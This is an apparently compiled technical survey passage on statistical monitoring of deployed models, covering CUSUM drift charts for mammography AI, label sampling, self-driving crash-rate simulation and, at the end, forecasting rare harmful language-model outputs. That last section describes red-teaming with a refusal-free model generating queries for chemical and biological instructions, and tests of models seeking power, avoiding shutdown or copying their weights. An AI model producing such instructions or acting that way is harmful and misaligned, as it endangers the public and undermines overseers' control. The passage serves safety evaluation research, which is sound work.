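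| Threshold | Reference value | Average delay | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5 | 1 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The delays agree with theory to within about 4%, but these settings are poorly suited to a drop of 0.6 standard deviations, for which the usual rule gives a reference value of 0.3. With a reference value of 0.6, the sum has no tendency to rise even after the drop and reaches the threshold only by chance. With a reference value of 1, it tends to fall. By a standard approximation, a reference value of 0.3 and a threshold of about 15.5 would produce as few false alarms as the settings in the bottom row, with an average delay of about 50 days instead of 424.

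In the second test, the team trained a small neural network and then changed its inputs. This again lowered the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.86 to 0.83. The detection delays stayed within 10% of theory, but false alarms often came much sooner. With a threshold of 4 and a reference value of 1, the average time to a false alarm was 1,038 days, against 8,197 in the first test. This is probably because false alarms come from rare chance runs of poor results, which depend on the exact shape of the distribution, while the delay depends mostly on the size of the drop. An operator should therefore estimate false alarms from the real model's AUC scores, not from a normal distribution.

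The third test used a real cancer-detection model and 12,800 mammography exams from patients without cancer. The model processed 100 exams a day. After 60 days, the team began applying a filter that removes noise from the images, as a clinic might do without telling the model's developer. They tracked specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the model correctly clears. With a threshold of 4 and a reference value of 0.5, the chart detected the change after 3.1 days on average, with 285 days between false alarms. With a threshold of 5, detection took 4.1 days, with 990 days between false alarms.

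The filter improved specificity, from 0.837 to 0.876, so the experiment tests how quickly the chart detects a change, not specifically a decline. It also doesn't show whether the filter made the model miss more cancers. Prathapan and colleagues chose specificity, which doesn't count missed cancers, partly because the data contained few cancers. A clinic would also see few cancers, so it would need much longer to measure the rate of missed cancers, the more dangerous failure, than to measure specificity. If 1 exam in 200 shows cancer, a clinic that labels 100 exams a day needs about 96 days to collect 48 cancers.

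A CUSUM chart also needs a baseline, because it assumes the normal mean and variance are known (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*). If an operator estimates the mean from 60 days of data, the estimate is typically off by 0.13 standard deviations. On a chart for declines with a threshold of 4 and a reference value of 0.5, overestimating the mean by that much shortens the interval between false alarms from about 340 days to 150.

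### Checking more cases a day

The standard deviation in these simulations depends on how many cases the operator labels. If a model is right on 86% of cases and staff label n cases a day, the daily score has a standard deviation of √(0.86 × 0.14 / n) from chance alone. For 48 cases that is 0.05, the figure in the first simulation. Labelling four times as many cases halves the standard deviation, so the same drop in the score spans twice as many standard deviations.

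The table shows the effect for a drop from 86% to 83%. Each row uses a chart that detects only declines, with the reference value at half the drop and the threshold set to give one false alarm every 1,000 days.

| Cases labelled a day | Drop, in standard deviations | Average delay | Cases labelled during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 65 days | 780 |
| 48 | 0.6 | 24 days | 1,130 |
| 192 | 1.2 | 7.8 days | 1,490 |
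| 768 | 2.4 | 2.4 days | 1,860 |

Quadrupling the daily number of cases cuts the delay to about a third rather than a quarter, because one false alarm per 1,000 days is a stricter standard when those days contain 768,000 cases than when they contain 12,000.

The benefit also shrinks in absolute terms. Suppose the model reads 1,000 cancer-free exams a day, so the drop causes 30 extra false positives a day. Raising the number of labels from 12 to 48 a day avoids about 1,250 of these false positives per drop. Raising it from 192 to 768 avoids about 160 and requires 576 more labels every day, including days when nothing is wrong.

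A follow-up, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), found that about 40 cases a day were enough to give almost no false alarms in 60 days, at settings that kept the detection delay short. *AIM-CU* (2025) describes a tool that calculates the chart's settings from the false-alarm rate an operator will accept.

Choosing a threshold still involves a trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict disease risk, inserted a shift halfway through each of 48 simulated runs. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also cut the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and doubled the average detection delay.

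### Monitoring without labels

The cheapest plan is to monitor a quantity that requires no labels. In the follow-up, Prathapan and colleagues tracked the share of exams that the model classified as negative. Detecting a shift of 1.5 standard deviations took five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms.

This works for changes that affect many healthy patients, but it's nearly useless for missed cancers. If 1 exam in 200 again shows cancer and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, the share of exams called negative rises by only 0.2 percentage points. With 100 exams a day, that is about 0.05 standard deviations, far too little for a chart to detect in a useful time.

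Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two commercial chest X-ray systems without labels, using past scans from two British hospital trusts. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The team used each patient's age and sex to predict how likely a system was to report a given finding, then used CUSUM charts to detect departures from those predictions. They set each threshold so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated runs without drift produced a false alarm. An operator with 20 charts, one for increases and one for decreases in each of ten findings, should therefore expect about one false alarm per study period.

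The systems' outputs stayed mostly stable, though the team could report this for only one site because the platform deletes raw data after 30 days. The team also asked radiology staff to accept or reject the systems' readings in ten sessions over three months. At one site, staff agreed with the AI more often over time, which the team interpreted as possible automation bias, a growing tendency to trust the machine. If so, a hospital that used staff agreement in place of labels could mistake the rising agreement for an improvement in the model.

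Changes in a model's inputs are another signal that needs no new labels, but they are also unreliable. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021), in *MLDEMON*, argue that input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. A spam filter may receive the same kinds of email as before while users change their minds about what counts as spam. The inputs look normal, and only new labels can reveal the extra errors. Conversely, the image filter applied to the mammograms changed every image and improved specificity. Andersen and colleagues likewise call the relation between such indirect signals and actual performance highly unpredictable.

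### When to buy labels

Ginart and colleagues compared three ways to spend a label budget. Periodic querying requests a batch of labels at fixed intervals. Request-and-reverify, an earlier method, requests labels only when a detector finds something unusual in the inputs or in the model's confidence. Their own method, MLDEMON, requests more labels when the detector's readings are unusual, but always keeps the gap between labels within a fixed maximum.

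The maximum gap depends on how fast accuracy can change. To know accuracy to within ε takes roughly 1/ε² labels. If accuracy can move by at most Δ per case, those labels go out of date after about ε/Δ cases. The share of cases to label is the first number divided by the second:

sampling rate ≈ Δ/ε³

Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and its accuracy can change by at most one percentage point a day, so Δ, the maximum change per case, is one in a million. To keep the accuracy estimate within five points of the true value, the operator needs about 400 labels every five days, or 0.8% of cases. Keeping it within 2.5 points takes eight times as many. The formula leaves out constants, so it is better for comparing plans than for setting an exact number of labels. An operator who only needs to know whether accuracy is above some minimum can label fewer cases while the estimate is well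 above it.

The team tested the methods on eight streams of data, including a real email inbox, Australian weather records, and photographs of faces in which more and more people wore masks. They scored each method in three ways on each stream. MLDEMON had the best trade-off between labels and error in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and in the other five it was between 7% and 22% worse than the best method. Request-and-reverify did worse than plain periodic checks in several comparisons because its detector missed important changes. It therefore seems worth collecting some labels regardless of what the detector finds. The experiments assumed that experts answer immediately and never make mistakes, which is optimistic for medicine.

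More recent methods are designed to get more precision from each expert label. In prediction-powered inference, the operator has a cheap model grade a very large number of cases, buys expert labels for a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the model's average error. If 14% of cases are errors and the model's grade differs from the experts' on 5% of cases, the operator needs less than half as many expert labels for the same precision as with expert labels alone. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* considers hospitals with several graders at different prices, from a basic triage model to a specialist reading the patient's chart.

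### Which items to label

Content moderators usually review items that a classifier has flagged, because most violations are among them. A sample chosen this way overstates how common violations are. In one setting of Leipus's marketplace simulation, 5,000 of the million listings (0.5%) are counterfeit. The classifier flags 85% of the counterfeits and 10% of the genuine listings. In one plan, moderators review 80% of flagged listings and 5% of the rest. Of the roughly 128,000 listings they review, 2.7% are counterfeit, more than five times the true rate.

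The correction is to weight each reviewed listing by the number of listings it represents. A flagged listing gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and an unflagged one gets 1/0.05, or 20. The sample contains about 3,400 flagged counterfeits and 37.5 unflagged ones, and 3,400 × 1.25 + 37.5 × 20 is 5,000, the correct total. If moderators had reviewed only flagged listings, no weighting could have recovered the 750 counterfeits that the classifier missed.

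Leipus warns in the summary of his thesis that targeted sampling may introduce a noticeable bias, but in his results the bias was negligible after reweighting, even for strongly targeted plans. This is partly because he corrected for his simulated moderators' mistakes with the exact error rates he had used to generate them. The moderators wrongly flag 5% of genuine listings. If the real rate were 4.9% and the platform still assumed 5%, the estimate would be 0.38% instead of 0.5%.

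Moderators' mistakes also determine whether targeting is worthwhile. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in the estimated number of counterfeits, calculated from Leipus's settings and assuming a true number of 5,000. The last row is for a random sample the same size as his largest targeted plan.

| Plan | Listings reviewed | Typical error, his moderators | Typical error, perfect moderators |
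|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 50,000 | 1,190 | 310 |
| Random 10% | 100,000 | 840 | 210 |
| 80% of flagged, 5% of the rest | 128,000 | 1,100 | 120 |
| 95% of flagged, 20% of the rest | 278,000 | 550 | 60 |
| Random 28% | 278,000 | 500 | 110 |

Targeting works very well with perfect moderators, but his moderators make mistakes. With them, a random sample of 100,000 listings gives a better estimate than a targeted sample of 128,000, and his most generous targeted plan does slightly worse than a random sample of the same size. Most mistakes involve genuine listings, which are spread over the whole site, and each mistake on a lightly sampled listing is counted 20 times in the estimate. A platform with moderators like these should get a second opinion on flagged items before it invests in targeting.

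Leipus also varied the classifier's decision threshold, the score above which it flags a listing, and found no consistent effect on bias. But in that version of the simulation, the chance of review depended on the score itself, not on whether it passed the threshold, so the threshold could not have changed which listings moderators saw. The threshold would matter in the plans above, because a stricter one flags fewer genuine listings but leaves more counterfeits among those that moderators rarely review.

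### The designer chooses the decline

Researchers decided in advance how performance would change in each simulated decline. Prathapan and colleagues simulated an overnight change. Ginart and colleagues' guarantees hold only if performance changes gradually, so a sudden drop just after one batch of labels could go undetected until the next.

The designer of a chart also chooses the size of change it should detect. Luis and colleagues designed their charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a system reports a finding. If a system normally reports a finding on 10% of scans, doubling the odds raises that to 18%. A chart designed to detect this doubling adds 0.60 to its sum for each positive report and subtracts 0.095 for each negative one, so the sum tends to rise only if more than 13.8% of reports are positive. If the share rose from 10% to 13%, the sum would still tend to fall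 back to zero, and the chart could miss the change for a long time.

A decline may also affect only some patients. Kundu (2025) examined breast-cancer models by age, race, breast density, scanning technology and clinical site, and found groups for which each model was biased. Suppose a clinic labels 192 cases a day, and a new scanner used for a tenth of patients lowers the model's accuracy from 86% to 83% for only those patients. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The chart in the earlier table, which detects a three-point drop across all patients in 7.8 days, would take about 410 days to detect this smaller drop. Separate charts for ten equal groups would detect the decline in about 78 days with the same total number of false alarms, but only if the clinic had grouped patients by scanner.

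## Crash rates of self-driving cars estimated in simulation

A company has few deaths from which to estimate how often its self-driving cars kill someone, because even human drivers in the United States had only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence.

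| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

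The first row comes from the rule of three. The calculation in the last row assumes a 20% chance of missing the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has now covered about that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter.

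But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. The fleet would need 435 million miles to support the same conclusion after one death, and 578 million after two. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury because, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it doesn't yet have enough miles to report them separately. Waymo had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

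The calculation also assumes that the cars and their use stay the same, a point that *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes from Lorenzo Strigini. If a company changed its driving software every quarter and treated each version as new, 50 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

A simulator can test each version before it goes on the road, but plain sampling would take 100 million runs to estimate a crash rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Researchers therefore use methods that make crashes more common in the simulator, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

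### Importance sampling

Each simulated run has conditions x, such as the weather and the positions and speeds of other cars. The base distribution, b(x), describes how often those conditions occur in real traffic. In importance sampling, the operator draws the conditions from a different distribution, the proposal g(x), which favours dangerous ones. Each run that ends in a failure then counts not as 1 but as a weight, b(x)/g(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs:

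estimate = (1/n) × Σ b(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. A dangerous condition x appears with probability g(x) and then counts as b(x)/g(x), so its average contribution is g(x) × b(x)/g(x) = b(x), the same as in real traffic. This holds only if g(x) is above zero for every condition in which a failure can happen.

In an invented example, a car crashes in 1% of encounters where another vehicle cuts in sharply, in 20% of encounters with debris on the road, and in no others. Cut-ins make up 1 in 1,000 encounters and debris 1 in 10,000, so the true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.2, or 3 in 100,000. The table shows the results an operator could expect from 10,000 simulated runs that include both dangers more often than real driving does.

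| Encounter | Share of real traffic | Share of runs | Weight | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.89% | 25% | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-in | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Debris | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 | 500 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to 0.3, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives 3 in 100,000, the correct rate. The standard error is about 5.5% of the rate. Plain sampling would need 11 million runs to get the same standard error.

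If the operator hasn't thought of debris and splits the runs equally between ordinary traffic and cut-ins, the estimate falls to 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. The standard error is only 14%, and nothing else in the results would reveal the mistake.

A common precaution is to draw some runs from the base distribution. If the operator draws a tenth of the runs this way, debris appears in 1 run in 100,000 and has a weight of 10. About 98% of batches of 10,000 runs will still contain no debris crash and give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000. In the other 2%, a single debris crash raises the estimate to about 34 times the true rate. The average over all batches is correct, but an operator who runs only one batch will almost certainly get an estimate that is much too low.

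### Testing a whole driving system

The best proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real traffic. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one run would be enough. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, so researchers approximate the proposal instead. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of simulations, pick out the most dangerous runs, shift the proposal towards the conditions in those runs, and repeat.

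In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used this method to test complete driving systems, from sensors to steering. They built a photorealistic simulator on Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine, and reproduced about 2 km of a Californian highway. Neural networks trained to imitate human drivers in recordings of real traffic drove five other cars. The researchers counted a run as dangerous if the time to a collision, measured from the centre of the tested car, fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

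The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For a system that relied mainly on lidar, a laser sensor, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave an estimated rate of about 2.0 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.9. Plain sampling with 1.3 million runs gave 1.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.3.

The speed-up doesn't count the runs used to learn the proposal. For the lidar system, the team used 500,000 runs for this, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 0.45 in 100,000 at this threshold, half that of importance sampling. The method did better on a second system, which steered by camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate. Learning its proposal took only 20,000 runs. At the strictest threshold reported for this system, importance sampling cut the variance by a factor of about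 six, or between four and five if the learning runs are included.

The proposals may also have missed some failures. At all four thresholds reported for the camera system, importance sampling gave a rate between 44% and 67% of the one from plain sampling. Most of these differences could be due to chance, and the four results overlap because a run that passes the strictest threshold also passes the others. Still, an operator should keep a plain sample large enough to check the estimate at a threshold where failures are fairly common.

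The proposals also helped identify what makes the cars unsafe. They tended to box in the tested car with other vehicles, and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. An engineer can look for the same situations in road recordings.

### A crash rate of 1 in 200 trillion

Simulated camera images don't look quite like real ones, so a system trained on real images may make different mistakes in a simulator. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) took an obstacle detector trained on real photographs and recorded which vehicles it missed. They trained a small neural network to predict the chance of a miss from 14 numbers describing the vehicle's type, position and angle, and how much of it was hidden. This perception error model replaced the detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so they didn't need simulated images.

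In one test, a car follows another for five seconds. The front car brakes suddenly, and the rear car must detect it in time to stop. The detector is right more than 90% of the time, and a crash requires a long series of misses, so 10,000 ordinary simulation runs produced no crashes.

Innes and Ramamoorthy first tried a crude proposal that gave the detector a 50% chance of missing the car in every frame. It produced 77 crashes in 100 runs but gave an estimated crash rate of about 3 in 10⁴⁸. The problem was that a run's weight is the product of the weights of its 100 frames, and the proposal caused many misses while the cars were still far apart. Each of these misses made the run much less likely under the real detector without bringing it closer to a crash, so nearly all the weights were tiny.

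The adaptive proposal learned to leave the detector's output unchanged at long range and make it fail only at distances where braking mattered. After ten learning rounds of 100 runs each, 52 of the final 100 runs ended in a crash. The estimated crash rate was 5 in 10¹⁵, with a standard error of about 4 in 10¹⁵. Plain sampling would need about 200 trillion runs to see one such crash, so the speed-up is enormous, but nobody can check the estimate by plain sampling.

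The estimate is best treated as a demonstration of the method, because the simulator drew each frame's misses independently once the 14 numbers were fixed, while real misses often have a shared cause. Suppose low sun blinds the camera for a full second in one such encounter in a million, and the car crashes each time. The crash rate would then be at least 1 in a million, 200 million times the estimate. A risk assessment for two emergency generators would make the same mistake if it left out contaminated fuel, which could stop both. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections affect detection and that their 14 numbers leave these out.

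### Breaking a crash into steps

Multilevel splitting avoids weights by dividing a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, a car must come within 10 metres of an obstacle, and then within 3 metres, before it can crash. If 1% of runs come within 10 metres, 1% of those come within 3 metres, and 1% of those end in a crash, the crash rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million runs.

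An operator starts with 10,000 runs, and about 100 come within 10 metres. The simulator saves the state of each of these runs when it reaches that distance. The operator then starts 10,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random events, and about 100 of them come within 3 metres. Another 10,000 runs from there produce about 100 crashes. Multiplying the three shares, each about 1%, gives an estimated crash rate of about one per million runs.

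If the new runs were independent, the standard error would be about 10% for each share and about 17% for their product. Plain sampling would need about 34 million runs to reach the same precision, compared with the 30,000 used here. But many runs share the same early history, so the true error is larger.

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels from the simulated runs. The operator gives each run a safety score, discards the safest runs, and replaces them with copies of the others. Each copy restarts from the moment the original became more dangerous than the discarded runs. The operator repeats this until some runs fail. If each round keeps a share c of the runs, the estimated failure rate after k rounds is c^k times the share of the final runs that fail.

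Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied this to a four-second highway lane change in CommonRoad, another driving simulator. A perception error model again represented the tested car's lidar. They began with 250 runs, discarded 25 each round, and estimated how often the car broke each of four traffic rules. They also made 100,000 plain runs for comparison. The table gives violations per 100,000 runs.

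| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | Adaptive importance sampling | 250 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 910 | 880 | 0.7 | 1,200 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 200 | 150 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 360 | 470 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting gave fairly close estimates for the first three rules. Importance sampling failed badly on all four, although it had worked in the simpler braking test. For the third rule, its proposal distribution produced more violations as learning went on, but the estimated rate kept falling. This suggests that the distribution was concentrated on an unlikely kind of violation and missed the common ones.

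Splitting also did poorly on the rarest rule, which had a violation rate of 4.8 in 100,000 runs. To reach a rate that low, splitting needs about 94 rounds, or roughly 2,600 full and partial runs, whereas plain sampling would take about 21,000 runs to find a single violation. Under ideal conditions, splitting's error would be about 20%, but its actual estimate was seven times too high on average, and the spread over repeated trials was five times the estimate. The 4.8 in 100,000 rate is also uncertain because it is based on about five violations, but that uncertainty is too small to explain a sevenfold overestimate.

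Splitting ran into trouble partly because all the surviving runs sometimes had the same safety score, which left no safer runs to discard. The method needs a score that worsens gradually before a failure, so it would help little in finding failures that happen without warning, such as a steering computer suddenly shutting down.

### Combining real and simulated miles

All these methods estimate the failure rate inside the simulator. If the simulator is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove the error. An operator can correct for this with a limited number of real tests by using the simulator as a control variate, a second measurement whose errors help cancel those in the real tests.

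Suppose the operator records n real encounters and then recreates each one in the simulator. Write y for the real outcome of an encounter (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and x for the simulated outcome. The operator also simulates a very large number of other encounters of the same kinds, which gives the simulator's overall failure rate, m, almost exactly. The estimate of the real failure rate is

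mean of y − β × (mean of x − m)

If the n recorded encounters happen to be unusually dangerous, their simulated failure rate will be above m, so the formula lowers the estimate of the real rate to compensate. The factor β sets the size of this adjustment.

On average, the mean of x equals m, so the adjustment averages zero and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β. That holds even if the simulator crashes twice as often as the real car. The adjustment can still reduce the variance, which is

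(σ_y² − 2βρσ_xσ_y + β²σ_x²) / n

where σ_y and σ_x are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes and ρ is the correlation between them. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = ρσ_y/σ_x. Substituting this back gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) × σ_y²/n

Without the simulator, the variance would be σ_y²/n. Using the simulator multiplies this variance, and therefore the number of real tests needed for a given precision, by 1 − ρ².

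| Correlation | Real tests still needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 98% |

A mediocre simulator saves few real tests. For rare failures, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is roughly √(a × d), where a is the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and d is the share of simulated failures that also happened in reality. If a simulator reproduces half of the real crashes, and half of its simulated crashes also happened in reality, the correlation is 0.5 and the operator needs a quarter fewer real tests. The table assumes unlimited simulated runs, but an operator with ten times as many simulated runs as real tests gets 91% of the saving shown.

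*Sim2Val* (2025) applies control variates to paired simulated and real tests of self-driving systems and four-legged robots, and finds that they reduce the number of real tests needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference, the closely related method that corrects a cheap grader with a few expert labels. For robots that handle objects, this saved about 20% to 25% of real trials, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.45 to 0.5 by the formula above.

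The method has two weaknesses for rare crashes. The extra simulated encounters must have the same mix of conditions as the real ones. If debris is common on the road but rare in the simulator's traffic, m is too low for the encounters being corrected, and the estimate is biased. The operator also has to know the correlation, but cannot measure it from paired tests that contain no real crashes. The best substitute in that case is the correlation for a more common event, such as hard braking, but that correlation may be different.

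### How many miles and which logs

A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter needs 44 years to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. A simulator with a correlation of 0.9 would cut that to a little over eight years, which is still too long to guide a decision about the next software update.

Injury crash rates are much more practical to measure on the road than death rates. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 3.77 for human drivers. Measuring Waymo's rate to within 20% takes about 143 million miles, or nearly nine months of driving. If simulated and road results have a correlation of 0.9, it takes 27 million miles, or about seven weeks. An operator could therefore use road miles to track injuries and rely on simulation for deaths, as long as the simulator predicts the injuries correctly.

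Splitting also lets an operator check the simulator against road logs, by counting the early steps towards a crash, which are more common than crashes. Nuclear plants check their risk models in much the same way. In the three-step example, the simulator predicts that out of a million encounters, 10,000 will reach the first level, 100 will reach the second and one will end in a crash. If road logs show 200 per million reaching the second level, the simulator is wrong and the crash estimate should roughly double, even if nobody has crashed yet. The chance of going from the second level to a crash still has to come entirely from simulation.

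People can review all of the 100 or 200 logs that reach the second level. For the rest, an operator who wants to estimate the overall failure rate should sample each type of encounter in proportion to the square root of its failure rate. If boxed-in cars fail 100 times as often as others in the simulator, reviewers should read ten times as large a share of their logs. As with inspection intervals, the square root reduces the effect of errors in the simulated rate. Ordinary logs still need some random review, in case the simulator has missed a failure mode.

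### Do simulated and real failure rates agree?

None of the three driving studies compared its simulated failure rates with rates on real roads. In the splitting study, Innes and Ramamoorthy took the true failure rate from 100,000 runs of the same simulator that produced their estimates. They note that their simulated traffic followed a fixed script, whereas real drivers react. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on real traffic and cite earlier work showing that this kind of model reproduces human behaviour such as lane changes and hard braking. They still call real-world testing a gold standard in some sense, and say their method is most useful when the traffic model is accurate.

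Their recordings also couldn't show how people drive around a self-driving car. In an earlier version of its safety data, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo reported 57 rear-end crashes with injuries, nearly half of all its injury crashes. That was 44% fewer than human drivers would have had. For crashes at intersections, the reduction was 96%. If a simulator models intersections realistically but not how following drivers behave, its estimate for the most common kind of injury crash could be badly wrong.

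Simulated and real crash rates must also use the same definition of failure to be comparable. Over those 170.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.71 crashes with any injury per million miles, 0.28 in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 0.02 with a serious injury or death. A simulated collision rate could match or contradict the road data depending on which of these types of crash it covers.

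Independent data are limited. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This supports Waymo's claim of a large overall improvement, although Clubic notes that the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. The IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless a company publishes its mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), considers the current data too poor for continuous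 monitoring as fleets expand.

A company with its own simulator and logs could run the comparison itself. Suppose the simulator forecasts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for a new software version. If the forecast is right, the company should see about 13 injury crashes in 20 million miles, which is about five weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the company has a nearly 90% chance of seeing at least 21, which would rarely happen if the forecast were right. The same check on a forecast of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take about 1.2 billion miles, or six years.

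## Rare outputs of language models estimated from risky queries and altered copies

A chatbot that only writes replies is easier to simulate than a car, because the developer can run the actual model and does not have to reproduce a road. Whether the chatbot fails still depends partly on chance, because users send different queries, some far riskier than others, and the model picks each word at random from a weighted list. It may refuse a query 9,999 times and give harmful instructions the next time.

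Researchers estimate the risk of the worst query among the many that users will send, and the probability of a bad reply to one particular query. To set a sampling rate, an operator needs a third quantity, the failure rate, which is the average probability of a bad reply over all queries in the traffic, with popular queries counting more.

Wu and Hilton began this work with a simple case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a random input makes one chosen token (a word or part of a word) the model's most likely next token, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Later studies apply both ideas to whole replies.

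### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one reply to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Suppose a developer sends each of 1,000 test queries once, and every reply is safe. The result looks the same whether the riskiest query fails 1 time in 100 or 1 time in a billion. The developer can distinguish these cases using elicitation probabilities, which also show how quickly risk grows as the developer tries more queries.

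To extrapolate that growth, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −3.1 when p is 1 in 10 billion to −1.5 when it is 1 in 100 and 0.4 when it is 1 in 2. The conversion is useful because of a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the share of queries that score above ψ shrinks exponentially at the top end. If S(ψ) is that share, its logarithm is then a straight line:

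ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The riskiest of n queries should have a score that about 1 query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has one of 1 in a million. About 1 query in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, so we can use the tenth's probability as an estimate for the riskiest of 100 queries. The table extends the line through these two points.

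| Number of queries | Highest score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

A model that looks very safe in the test should therefore receive, among its first million queries, one that produces harmful output about once in every 15 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is fitted to. If the riskiest test query had an elicitation probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 370. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

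### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information. For each of 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The team used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, for two Claude models and their base models.

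In most of these tests, the unwanted output was one fixed sentence containing the instructions, or a keyword within it. The model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so the team could calculate the probability of that sentence without sampling any replies. But a model can phrase the same instructions in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk.

They also tested misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. In this test, the queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice.

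The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
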